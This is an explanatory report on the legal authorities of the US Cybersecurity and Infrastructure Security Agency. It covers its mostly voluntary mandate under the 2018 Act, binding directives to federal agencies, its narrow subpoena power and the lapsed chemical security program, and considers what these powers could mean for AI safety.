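# CISA's founding law and its voluntary, defensive mandate: what the agency can and cannot do for AI safety

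## What did the 2018 law create?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security that protects the US federal government's non-military computer networks and helps companies, states and cities protect theirs. Congress created it by renaming an older part of the department in the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* (2018), Public Law 115-278 ("the 2018 Act"). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, is a separate law about how companies share data about threats.

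Much of CISA's work concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking and telecommunications whose failure would seriously harm the country. The government groups these systems into 16 sectors. In the 2018 Act, Congress gave some examples: electricity generation and distribution, information technology, telecommunications (including satellites), the electronic storage and transmission of financial and property records, and emergency communications.

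Each sector has a federal body responsible for it, called its sector agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy. The 2018 Act defines a sector agency as one that contributes "institutional knowledge and specialized expertise" and leads or supports programs for its sector. The Act called these bodies Sector-Specific Agencies, and Congress renamed them Sector Risk Management Agencies in January 2021. The role does not by itself make a body a regulator. PolicyRisk, an unofficial copy of the code, lists the duties as providing expertise to infrastructure owners and supporting programs, in coordination with CISA's director. Some sector agencies also regulate, but under other laws.

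AI safety advocates seek policies to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or through systems acting against their developers' intentions. They have reason to care about CISA because it is the civilian agency that would help a power company or a hospital withstand a cyber attack, including one that AI had made easier. The 2018 Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", so what CISA can do for AI safety under it depends on the general powers Congress gave the agency.

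### The office that came before

Until November 2018, CISA's work belonged to the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In the House debate of December 2017, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), the Democrat Nanette Barragán described NPPD as a small, under-resourced headquarters component. The department had set it up about a decade earlier for a much narrower job. A headquarters component is part of the secretary's support staff and ranks below operational agencies such as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) or Customs and Border Protection, which run their own operations in the field.

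NPPD also had a mix of duties. Besides its offices for cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and emergency communications, it housed the department's biometric identity office and the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings. Its cyber duties had grown gradually. A 2014 law authorized its operations center, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center. A 2015 law made NPPD the main federal hub for sharing "cyber threat indicators", the technical traces that an attack leaves behind. By 2017, as Representative Jim Langevin told the House, NPPD had two computer security incident response teams, and it ran EINSTEIN, a system that monitors federal network traffic for intrusions.

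The push to reorganize came from inside the department. A House subcommittee held a hearing on NPPD's reorganization in October 2015, with NPPD's leaders as witnesses. According to Langevin, the restructuring was the top legislative priority of Jeh Johnson, President Obama's last secretary of homeland security. In 2016, the department was therefore asking a Republican Congress for a new agency. Johnson's successor under President Trump, John Kelly, continued the request, as did Elaine Duke, who followed Kelly as acting secretary.

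The House Committee on Homeland Security gave the official reasons for the new structure in *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017, House Report 115-454). The change would let the department use its existing authorities more effectively, recruit better staff, and build trust with the companies and local governments it needed to share information with. On the floor, Barragán added that a clearer name would explain the mission to outsiders and lift morale, helping the agency compete for scarce specialists with private firms, the National Security Agency and the CIA. State and local officials had also begun asking for the department's help after Russia's attempts to hack the 2016 election.

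All of this is about organization and reputation. Nobody in the debate complained that NPPD lacked the power to make a company fix something. Nobody offered much evidence that a new name attracts talent, either; Barragán called that effect "our expectation". The committee held no hearing on the bill itself and instead cited thirteen earlier oversight hearings on related subjects.

### How the bill passed

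Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, introduced the bill, H.R. 3359, on July 24, 2017. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, was among the cosponsors, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote two days later. Three other House committees, including Energy and Commerce, also claimed jurisdiction, but they stood aside in December after exchanging letters with McCaul.

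By then the bill had changed, nearly always in favor of the sector agencies. In the committee's version, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), the director had to coordinate with sector agencies only "to the extent required by law". In the version that reached the floor, the director had to develop mechanisms for "active and frequent collaboration" with them and brief Congress on the results. The secretary now had to write the national infrastructure plan in coordination with them too. The floor text also softened the department's power to "identify priorities" for protective measures into a power to "make recommendations, including prioritization". It is hard to tell whether the other committees demanded these edits. Bill Shuster, who chaired Transportation and Infrastructure, made that committee's consent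 conditional on changes both sides had agreed, but he did not list them.

The House passed the bill on December 11, 2017, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. McCaul opened the debate by listing recent breaches, including the theft of data on 145.5 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. The Senate passed the bill with amendments almost ten months later, on October 3, 2018. The House accepted the amendments on November 13, and President Trump signed the bill on November 16.

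The Senate made modest amendments. Senators added a report on cloud security. They also made the secretary wait for a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, before deciding where in the department to put the Federal Protective Service. Finally, they inserted a sentence that cites a 2015 transportation law to protect the Department of Energy's authority as the lead agency for cybersecurity in the energy sector.

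The 2018 Act gives the secretary no new programmatic, regulatory or enforcement authority (section 5) and authorizes no extra money (section 6). Mike Gallagher, a cosponsor, was wrong when he told the House that the bill would "grant additional authorities" to the department's cybersecurity mission, because the text then before the House also ruled that out.

### Section 2202, verb by verb

The core of the 2018 Act is a new section, 2202, in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Its most important subsections are (c) and (e). Subsection (c) gives CISA's director eleven duties. Subsection (e) gives the secretary of homeland security seventeen responsibilities, which the secretary can delegate to the director. Every item in (c) follows the word "shall", so each one binds the director. What CISA can do to anyone else depends on the verbs that come after "shall".

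| What the official does | Items in section 2202 | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate and consult | (c)(2), (4), (6), (7), (10); (e)(1)(I), (M), (N) | Federal bodies, states, police, companies |
| Assess and plan | (c)(8); (e)(1)(A), (B), (E), (L) | Mostly the department's own analysts |
| Recommend | (e)(1)(C), (F), (G) | Government at every level, companies |
| Assist and inform | (c)(5); (e)(1)(H), (P) | Infrastructure owners, states, other agencies |
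| Request | (e)(1)(K) | Other agencies, states, companies |
| Carry out powers with legal force | (c)(3); (e)(1)(D), (Q) | Federal agencies; some handlers of dangerous chemicals |

The five items that do not fit these rows cover the leadership of the agency's own programs, emergency communications, the protection of sensitive material, authority over offices that the department had absorbed earlier, and a catch-all for "other duties". That leaves three of the twenty-eight items that clearly rest on an obligation for somebody outside CISA, and in each case the obligation comes from another statute. Item (c)(3), for example, refers to the law on federal information security, which is the basis for binding operational directives, or compulsory orders to civilian federal agencies. Item (e)(1)(D) refers to the department's right of access to information that other federal agencies hold. Section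 2202 by itself does not allow any official to order a private company to do anything.

Under (c)(5), the director must provide analyses, expertise and technical help to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "upon request", so they have to ask for it. This help is part of what the Act calls asset response, which means helping the victims of an incident protect their systems, identifying who else has the same weakness, judging how trouble in one sector or region might spread, sharing information with those pursuing the attacker, and advising on how to use federal resources to recover faster. All of these tasks are defensive, and nothing elsewhere in the section authorizes CISA to break into an adversary's computers.

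Item (e)(1)(F) is the power "to recommend measures necessary to protect" critical infrastructure, in coordination with other federal bodies and in cooperation with states and the private sector. Under this item, officials can only recommend a measure, even if they conclude that it is necessary. A company that does nothing, whether because it disagrees or because it doesn't want to pay, breaks no rule in section 2202.

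Item (e)(1)(K) works the same way for information. The department may "request additional information" from other agencies, states and the private sector about terrorist threats or any other area of responsibility the secretary assigns, which can include much of cybersecurity. The secretary may also enter into cooperative agreements to get the information. But an agreement requires both parties' consent, and the text sets no penalty for refusing. If CISA used this power to ask an AI company how it guards its systems, the company could decline. The department is in a stronger position with other federal agencies, because (e)(1)(D) directs the secretary to "ensure" access to what they hold.

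Under subsection (i), the savings clause, nothing in the new title affects the authority that any other federal department or agency, or any other part of Homeland Security, had on the day before the 2018 Act took effect. Section 5 repeats this and adds that the Act does not reduce any other agency's regulatory or enforcement power, so a sector agency that could fine a company before the Act could still do so afterward. CISA's task of coordinating "a national effort" under (c)(4) therefore does not let it overrule the bodies it coordinates.

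### What was new and what Congress carried over

The Act gave the agency a new name, put a director in charge in place of an under secretary, and renamed the divisions Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Security and Emergency Communications. It also gave the agency its own privacy officer and set deadlines for reporting back to Congress. The under secretary in office could stay on as director, and the officials running the old cybersecurity, infrastructure and emergency communications offices could stay on as assistant directors. The director's salary grade remained on the same statutory list as that of the department's under secretaries.

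Supporters cared most about the change in the agency's standing. Barragán told the House that the bill would make NPPD an operational agency "on par with the TSA or Customs and Border Protection". That comparison is right about rank within the department but could mislead about power, because TSA can order an airline to screen its passengers and the 2018 Act gave CISA no comparable authority. Barragán also praised the bill for bringing cyber analysts together with Federal Protective Service officers, but another clause allowed the secretary to move those officers elsewhere. The biometric identity office moved immediately to the department's management directorate.

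The House bill's text lets the secretary reallocate only a short list of functions belonging to two divisions, with 60 days' notice to Congress and the public. *House Bill Elevates Civilian Cybersecurity Agency* (2017), from the Washington think tank FDD, described a broader change, saying the bill enhanced the director's ability to reallocate the agency's resources.

Nearly everything else in the 2018 Act was older law with new section numbers. The House committee's report, which prints the old text beside the new, shows that Congress moved the paragraphs on the national infrastructure plan and the power to recommend protective measures from section 201 of the 2002 statute to section 2202, with light edits. The power to request information had also been in section 201. A separate provision on helping private owners "upon request", now section 655 of title 6, dates from 2002 too, according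 to the amendment history in the U.S. Code; the 2018 Act only renumbered it and updated its references. The Act also moved the provisions on the operations center, including a 2014 rule that no private entity has to ask for the department's help or follow its advice. CISA's reliance on consent therefore dates from the founding of the Department of Homeland Security, and the 2018 Act left it unchanged.

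The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill would impose no new operating requirements on the agency and no mandates on private companies, and that its effect on the federal budget would be negligible. The House Committee on Homeland Security adopted this estimate and expected the bill to require no rulemaking.

### "Non-regulatory" is a summary

The 2018 Act does not call CISA a voluntary or non-regulatory agency, though people often do, and the description is fair for most of section 2202. The closest the Act comes to "voluntary" is in the heading of an older section, which Congress renumbered, on protecting "voluntarily shared" information. The word "regulatory" appears mainly in section 5, where Congress granted no new regulatory authority and left existing authority in place.

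The 2018 Act also gave CISA some existing authority to regulate private parties. Item (e)(1)(Q) makes the secretary responsible for two regulatory programs. One is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a set of security requirements for high-risk chemical plants. The other covers the secure handling of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also serve as an explosive. Other clauses of the Act place CFATS inside CISA, have CISA carry out the ammonium nitrate regulations, and make the head of the Infrastructure Security Division responsible for both. The privacy officer's duties include assessing the effect of "proposed rules of the Agency" on personal information, which implies that the agency might propose rules.

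The 2018 law gave CISA no new power to regulate. The agency inherited two regulatory programs covering chemicals, but it had no general authority over the cybersecurity of private companies. Congress would need to pass another law for CISA to set binding rules for a new technology, though rule-making would not be new to the agency.

### The text today

Congress has amended section 2202 several times since. The current version is section 652 of title 6, and the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* has notes on each change. A December 2020 law put CISA in charge of the .gov domain. In January 2021, Congress added duties to train people and to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator in every state, along with an eighteenth item in subsection (e), on building the cybersecurity workforce. Later in 2021, Congress added a periodic review of whether CISA's programs for federal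 systems are keeping up with new technology and new threats. The 2022 amendments mostly tidied definitions and titles, such as renaming the assistant directors executive assistant directors. An unofficial copy, CustomsMobile's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, last checked by its publisher on June 13, 2026, lists no amendment after December 2022.

None of these changes altered the 2018 wording of items (c)(5), (e)(1)(F) and (e)(1)(K), and the savings clause differs only in using the new name for sector agencies. The qualifications that Congress set for the director in 2021 also fit a voluntary mandate. A nominee needs extensive knowledge of at least two of three fields (cybersecurity, infrastructure security and security risk management) and at least five years of experience in fostering "coordination and collaboration" between government and the private sector, but does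 not need experience in enforcing rules.

When Congress gave CISA new programs in these years, it usually made them voluntary. In a pilot from December 2021, CISA works with internet and cloud companies that volunteer to help find and disrupt hackers who use their services. The government may not spend money to "direct, pressure, coerce, or otherwise require" a company to act. In a 2022 pilot, CISA warns the owners of systems with weaknesses that ransomware gangs commonly exploit, but the owners don't have to act on the warnings.

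The exceptions are outside section 652. In January 2021 Congress gave the director a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable systems connected to the internet. That power is in the U.S. Code section *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, which is accompanied by a note headed "Prohibition on new regulatory authority". In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), Congress told CISA to write a mandatory reporting rule for private companies.

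## Whom can CISA compel?

CISA can give orders to civilian agencies in the federal executive branch, and it can make an internet provider identify one of its customers. It cannot order a private company to repair an insecure system. Some companies still have to follow CISA's standards because they sell services to the government or because a regulator has written the standards into its own rules.

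### Directives to civilian agencies

CISA's main compulsory tool is the binding operational directive (BOD), which Congress defined as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Section 3553 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code puts the secretary of homeland security in charge of developing directives and overseeing how agencies carry them out. In practice CISA does this work, because its director carries out the secretary's duties for federal networks under the 2018 Act.

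The secretary must follow the policies of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies run. OMB's director may revise or repeal a directive that departs from those policies.

Section 3553 also lets the secretary issue emergency directives. If a threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security, the secretary can order the agency's head to take any lawful action to protect its systems. Unlike a BOD, which can set a lasting routine for dealing with a general risk, an emergency directive responds to a particular danger.

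Both kinds of directive apply only to the executive branch, so they do not cover Congress, the courts, or state and local governments. They also exclude national security systems, such as those for intelligence work and military command, and certain other systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies operate. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, follows the same division, calling for new directives through CISA for civilian systems and leaving military and national security systems to other officials.

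Agencies are legally required to comply with a directive, but CISA cannot punish one that doesn't. It cannot fine the agency, discipline its officials or cut its budget. OMB's director is responsible for holding agencies to account. The 2014 text of the law, in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), refers the director to section 11303 of title 40, which lets OMB act through the budget, for example by recommending less money for an agency's information technology. This is an awkward penalty for poor security because an agency with less money may find it harder to fix its systems.

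### The 2021 directive on known exploited vulnerabilities

For example, CISA's directive BOD 22-01, issued on November 3, 2021, set deadlines for fixing software flaws that attackers were already using. An older directive, BOD 19-02, had told agencies to fix flaws on internet-facing systems if they scored "critical" or "high" on a standard severity scale. But that scale does not measure whether anyone is using a flaw. *BOD 22-01* notes that some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws, including ones with medium or low scores.

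Agencies also had far too many flaws to treat them all as urgent. The national database listed more than 160,000 at the time, and CISA estimated that attackers had used less than 4% of them. But of the flaws attackers did use, they were using 42% on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days.

CISA therefore set up a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A flaw has to meet three conditions to go on the list:

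- It has an identification number in the public system for cataloging flaws.
- CISA has reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

Once CISA listed a flaw, agencies had two weeks to fix it, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods if the risk was grave, and it gave no waivers. If an agency could not apply the fix in time, it had to take the affected equipment off its network, which could mean isolating it until it was repaired.

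Agencies would have remained exposed to some attacks even if they had met every deadline. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it, and agencies then have two weeks to fix it, but half of exploited flaws come under attack within two days of disclosure. Still, the catalog told agencies which flaws to fix first, and any company could use the same list for free.

Agencies had to report their progress through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal monitoring program, or through an older reporting system. CISA had to send a yearly status report to the secretary, OMB's director and the national cyber director. But SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* pointed out that the directive had no penalty for agencies that missed their deadlines. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that CISA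 address data quality problems in the monitoring program, and the department agreed. The accuracy of any compliance rate CISA calculates from that data depends on how far it has corrected those problems.

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, with BOD 26-04, which also "supersedes and revokes" BOD 19-02, according to ExecutiveGov. The KEV catalog remains, but a flaw's listing there is now one of four factors that decide how urgent a repair is. The others are whether the equipment is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. When it announced the change, CISA (2026) warned that artificial intelligence may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack on systems that lack it.

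For the most dangerous combination of factors, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an attacker had already broken in. They must start meeting the new deadlines by December 7, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The firm also noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed.

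### How well agencies obey

In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, its internal watchdog, published an audit of compliance with a different directive, BOD 25-01. CISA issued the directive in December 2024 and gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud software, such as email and document sharing. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the auditors found 88 of 102 agencies (86%) had not put all the mandatory settings in place. In February 2026, eight months after the deadline, 78 agencies (76%) still had not.

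Some of the missing settings were basic. For example, agencies had failed to block outdated ways of logging in or to require multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. The inspector general blamed the results on the fact that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. CISA did not respond to the report.

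The figures are somewhat better than the report's language suggests. The auditors wrote that compliance "had not improved" by February, but the number of agencies in full compliance had risen from 14 to 24. An agency also counted as non-compliant if it had missed a single mandatory setting, so the totals do not show how many agencies were nearly finished and how many had barely started. The audit covered cloud settings, so its percentages do not measure how quickly agencies fix flaws in the KEV catalog.

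Even so, three-quarters of agencies were still violating a compulsory order eight months after the deadline. The audit's explanation is plausible, since CISA could not impose a penalty, but the figures cannot prove that penalties would have fixed the problem. Some agencies may have lacked staff or money, or had old software incompatible with the new settings. Technical help would do more for those agencies than the threat of a penalty.

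Some outside experts nevertheless want CISA to issue more directives. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that a coalition was urging CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and doors. Government auditors had found that federal agencies were not taking required steps to secure this technology, and hackers had attacked the same kind of technology in the water sector that summer. A directive could make federal agencies protect the control systems in their own buildings, but it would not bind a city's water utility.

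### The subpoena for finding a device's owner

CISA's power to compel private parties is much narrower. CISA often finds an insecure device on the internet, such as an industrial controller, and can see only its IP address. The internet provider knows which customer is using that address, but the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally bars providers from giving customer information to the government without a subpoena or other legal process. CISA therefore could not identify and warn the owner.

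Attackers, by contrast, don't need to know who owns a device to break into it. *Senate Report 116-242*, on a bill to give CISA subpoena power, described how freely available tools were making it easy for attackers to find and exploit weak industrial control systems. Congress gave CISA that power in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

CISA can use the subpoena only if its analysts have reason to believe that the flaw relates to critical infrastructure and affects a type of device in industrial, commercial, scientific or government use. They must also be unable to identify the owner by other means. Home computers, phones and household routers are off limits. CISA's *Subpoena Process* sets out the steps:

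1. Analysts assess the risk to critical infrastructure.
2. CISA coordinates the subpoena with the Justice Department, and an authorized official signs it digitally.
3. CISA serves it on the company that knows the customer's identity, usually an internet provider.
4. If the company refuses to answer, the Justice Department can enforce the subpoena in federal district court.
5. CISA notifies the owner within seven days of learning who it is.

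The provider must hand over only four kinds of information: the customer's name, address, length and type of service, and telephone or other subscriber number, including a temporary network address. When CISA contacts the owner, it must say that responding is voluntary. CISA can therefore compel the internet provider, which usually has no control over the insecure device, but the owner can ignore the warning.

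CISA must also delete personal information it obtains by subpoena within six months, unless the person agrees to let the agency keep it. CISA's *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022) covered all 70 subpoenas that analysts had started preparing in 2021, 47 of which CISA issued that year. The agency's privacy officer concluded that staff had followed the procedures, but recommended better record-keeping because incomplete records had at first made it impossible to tell whether some people had consented.

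In 2022 CISA issued 122 subpoenas covering 544 devices. Its account of the results, CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023), makes it possible to follow what happened to them:

| Result of the 2022 subpoenas | Devices |
|---|---|
| CISA identified a critical infrastructure owner and sent a warning | 374 |
| The device was a decoy for attracting hackers, or its owner was not critical infrastructure | 118 |
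| CISA had received no answer to the subpoena by the end of the year | 52 |

The 374 devices belonged to 162 owners. CISA also followed up on cases from 2021, which brought the total for the year to 177 owners and 423 devices. Of the 177 owners, 109 never replied, 59 acknowledged the warning, and nine replied to some messages but not others.

CISA then used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for signs of repair. It concluded that 116 of the 423 devices, or 27%, appeared to have been fixed. CISA acknowledged that this measure is rough, since a device can vanish from Shodan for other reasons. CISA also did not compare these devices with similar ones whose owners had received no warning, so it is unclear how many of the 116 would have been fixed anyway. The subpoena solves the problem of finding owners, but most of the devices stayed unfixed even after CISA had found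 their owners.

CISA made changes in 2022 that may have improved how owners responded. In September it moved the job of contacting them from headquarters to its regional offices, whose staff know local companies better, and introduced an automated system for tracking cases. CISA reported that owners' responses improved significantly in 2023, though its 2022 review gave no figures for 2023.

The subpoena would do little to help CISA oversee a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. If CISA found an insecure industrial controller at a data center and could not identify the owner, the subpoena might help it do so. CISA could not use the subpoena to obtain a model's test results, inspect the developer's security or demand a repair.

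### How CISA's standards reach companies

A company may still have to follow CISA's standards, usually because it sells to the government. Directives cover federal information even when a contractor stores or processes it, so an agency must make sure its contractors meet the deadlines. Under the 2021 directive, a commercial provider reported unrepaired flaws to the agency that used its service, and the agency, which kept the legal duty to CISA, reported them to CISA.

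Cloud companies have another reason to comply. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for federal use and turns CISA's directives into conditions of certification. FedRAMP (2022) instructed cloud providers on how to follow the 2021 directive. After CISA released BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) announced that new rules on finding, fixing and reporting flaws would become mandatory for all certified services on December 7, 2026. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective plan, with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it.

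FedRAMP had begun developing these rules in 2025, before CISA issued the directive. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. The directive moved the final deadline almost ten months earlier for every certified cloud service, even though CISA cannot give those companies orders.

A cloud provider that loses its certification could lose federal customers, so CISA's standards may have more force with a cloud company than with a federal agency. However, the rules are somewhat more flexible for providers. They can miss the deadline for fixing a known exploited flaw if they have valid technical reasons, and for many other flaws they can reduce the danger without fully repairing the software.

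BOD 26-04 does not bind other contractors directly, but it affects them through their individual contracts. CISA told agencies to review those contracts to make sure contractors can help them comply. How much this achieves depends on the agencies. In June 2026 GAO reported on eight cloud systems at the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The agencies had fully carried out three key practices for cloud security for only three of the eight systems. GAO chose which agencies and systems to study, so the result may not be typical of the whole government, but it shows that putting a requirement in a contract is not enough if nobody checks on the contractor.

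Companies that don't sell to the government are free to ignore BOD 26-04, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that the agency "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

CISA's standards can also become binding when a regulator adopts them. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which aimed to keep China, Russia and other "countries of concern" from obtaining large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. He told the Justice Department to write a rule and CISA to write the accompanying security requirements. The rule took effect in April 2025. It bans some transactions and allows others, including certain vendor, employment and investment agreements, only if the company meets CISA's requirements, such as access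 controls and encryption.

A company that enters into one of these agreements without meeting the requirements can face civil or criminal penalties. The Justice Department enforces the requirements using the president's emergency economic powers, and CISA gains no enforcement power. The arrangement worked because another department already had legal authority over the transactions and needed technical standards. CISA's guidance on AI security could become binding in the same way, but only if a regulator with authority over AI companies adopted it.

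Congress can also give CISA compulsory powers for a particular purpose, as it did for incident reporting in CIRCIA. That law includes its own subpoena power, and according to the text at congress.wiki, CISA's director can refer a company that does not comply to the attorney general for a civil action. State and local governments are exempt from this enforcement.

| Party | Power | Trigger | Penalty for refusing |
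|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | Binding operational directive | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk | None from CISA; OMB can act through the budget |
| Civilian federal agencies | Emergency directive | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | None from CISA; OMB can act through the budget |
| Internet providers and similar companies | Subpoena for a customer's identity | An insecure critical infrastructure device with an unknown owner | Court enforcement by the Justice Department |
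| Owners of insecure devices | Warning only | CISA learns who they are | None |
| Companies that must report under CIRCIA | Request for information, then a subpoena | A suspected failure to report | Civil action by the attorney general; possible contempt of court |
| Cloud providers with federal certification | FedRAMP rules that match CISA's directive | Getting or keeping certification | Loss of certification |
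| Companies making restricted data deals | Justice Department rule that includes CISA's requirements | Certain agreements involving countries of concern | Civil or criminal penalties |

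## What happened when CISA was given rules to enforce?

Congress has twice put CISA in charge of rules for private companies. The agency inherited the chemical security program CFATS in 2018 and enforced it until July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire. In 2022 Congress passed CIRCIA, which tells CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. CISA has written the rule, but it had not taken effect by mid-November 2026.

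The main argument against giving CISA such powers is that companies would trust it less. Most companies don't have to tell CISA about their weak spots, so the agency relies on their goodwill. A company that has just found an intruder in its network may want to call CISA for help, but its lawyers may advise against it if the same agency can subpoena the company or pass what it learns to a regulator. If the argument is right, each new power to compel companies reduces the information they share voluntarily.

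### How CISA regulated chemical plants

In a 2006 spending law, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for high-risk chemical facilities, and the department started the CFATS program the next year. The program was meant to keep terrorists from attacking a plant, releasing its chemicals or stealing them to make a weapon. GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security* explains how the program worked.

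The department listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and set threshold quantities for them. A facility that held at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or planned to, had to tell CISA, which then decided whether the facility was high-risk. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities (7%) were designated high-risk. The law exempted some facilities, such as public water systems and sites under maritime security rules.

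CISA sorted the high-risk facilities into tiers, and each one had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, access control and cybersecurity. The program called for an inspection every two years to check whether the facility was following its plan. If it wasn't, CISA could order it to correct the problem. The regulations also allowed fines and, as a last resort, an order to stop operating.

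Facilities also had to run background checks on staff and on visitors who would enter sensitive areas without an escort. The checks covered identity, criminal history, the right to work, and terrorist ties. Companies had no access to the government's terrorist watchlist, so they could not do the terrorism check alone. The government began checking names for the highest-risk facilities in December 2015, and CISA extended the service to all high-risk facilities in July 2019.

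### Did the program make plants safer?

The department's chemical facility security program probably reduced vulnerability, but nobody has measured by how much. HSToday's *GAO: DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability* reports that GAO credited the department with improvements since 2013. Officials had begun verifying the information facilities reported about themselves and, after earlier criticism, had revised how they scored threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. GAO still wanted the department to measure how much the program was reducing vulnerability.

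That measurement is now harder to make. CISA officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had not assessed how ending the program affected security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection and enforcement data itself but found that CISA no longer maintained it well enough to rely on.

The remaining evidence comes mostly from CISA itself. Its inspectors had found intrusion alarms that nobody monitored, poor controls over mislabeled chemicals and missing background checks. A few months after the program lapsed, HSToday reported CISA's estimate that hundreds of security gaps had already gone unidentified. These were real defects, but counting them does not show how many attacks the program prevented.

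The watchlist checks produced a firmer number: 13 matches among the roughly 500,000 people CISA vetted. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but a chemical company would presumably want to know about it. According to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*, a CISA official estimated that the missed checks would "likely" have identified a known or suspected terrorist in the four months after the program lapsed. But 13 matches in about seven and a half years is about one every seven months, so the chance of a match in any four-month period was closer to 50%, unless the rate rose once CISA was vetting for every high-risk facility.

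### The lapse

CFATS's authority was temporary, and Congress had to renew it. In July 2023 the Senate failed to pass H.R. 4470, the bill to extend it, and the authority expired on July 28. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reported that CISA told facilities the same day that the regulation no longer bound them and encouraged them to keep their security measures anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the roughly 100 inspectors stayed on the job but switched to work that was voluntary for facilities.

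Congress has not revived the program. In a letter to GAO dated August 24, 2026, the department still described the authority as expired and said that CISA could no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, accept inspections or carry out security plans.

The voluntary work also shrank. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a trade blog, quoted a fiscal 2026 budget summary that listed cuts of $40 million and 178 full-time positions. The summary cited the end of CFATS as a reason for cutting inspectors. It also proposed eliminating ChemLock, the free advisory program CISA had been directing chemical companies to. CISA has kept parts of ChemLock but dropped most of its on-site assessments. Former CFATS inspectors had provided much of the agency's direct support to facilities, so losing the regulation also weakened the case for paying them.

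### What chemical companies thought of their regulator

Chemical industry trade groups lobbied to keep CFATS, which suggests that regulation had not destroyed companies' trust in CISA. The Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates urged senators to pass the extension, and the president of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's best-known lobby, argued for restoring the program in the BIC Magazine article *Our chemical facilities are vulnerable to attack, ACC president says*.

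GAO's interviews with the sector's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies support the same conclusion. The representatives said their long-standing contacts at CISA knew their plants well, and that they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly without fear that CISA would punish them. They said trust in CISA had since eroded, but they blamed staff cuts. The number of CISA employees working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and companies no longer knew whom to call.

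Relations may have been good partly because inspectors preferred repairs to penalties. After the lapse, a representative of Brenntag, a chemical distributor, told Quartz that CISA's staff were "into the find it and fix it". This approach keeps companies talking to inspectors, but it would be less effective against a company that had no intention of fixing anything.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. GAO chose the six companies partly on CISA's recommendation and warned that their views might not be typical. Brenntag was one of them, so its opinion appears in both sources. Nobody compared regulated plants with similar unregulated ones or measured trust before 2007.

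Chemical companies also had reasons to like CFATS. It gave them access to the watchlist, which they could not buy or build, and every group GAO interviewed called losing that access its biggest problem. GAO recommended that CISA offer watchlist checks voluntarily, but the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. Large companies may also have welcomed a rule that bound their competitors. The Brenntag representative expected his own firm to keep up its security but worried about companies under more financial pressure.

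CFATS therefore shows that CISA can regulate its partners without losing their trust. CIRCIA will be a better test of whether companies would be as content with a rule that gave them less in return.

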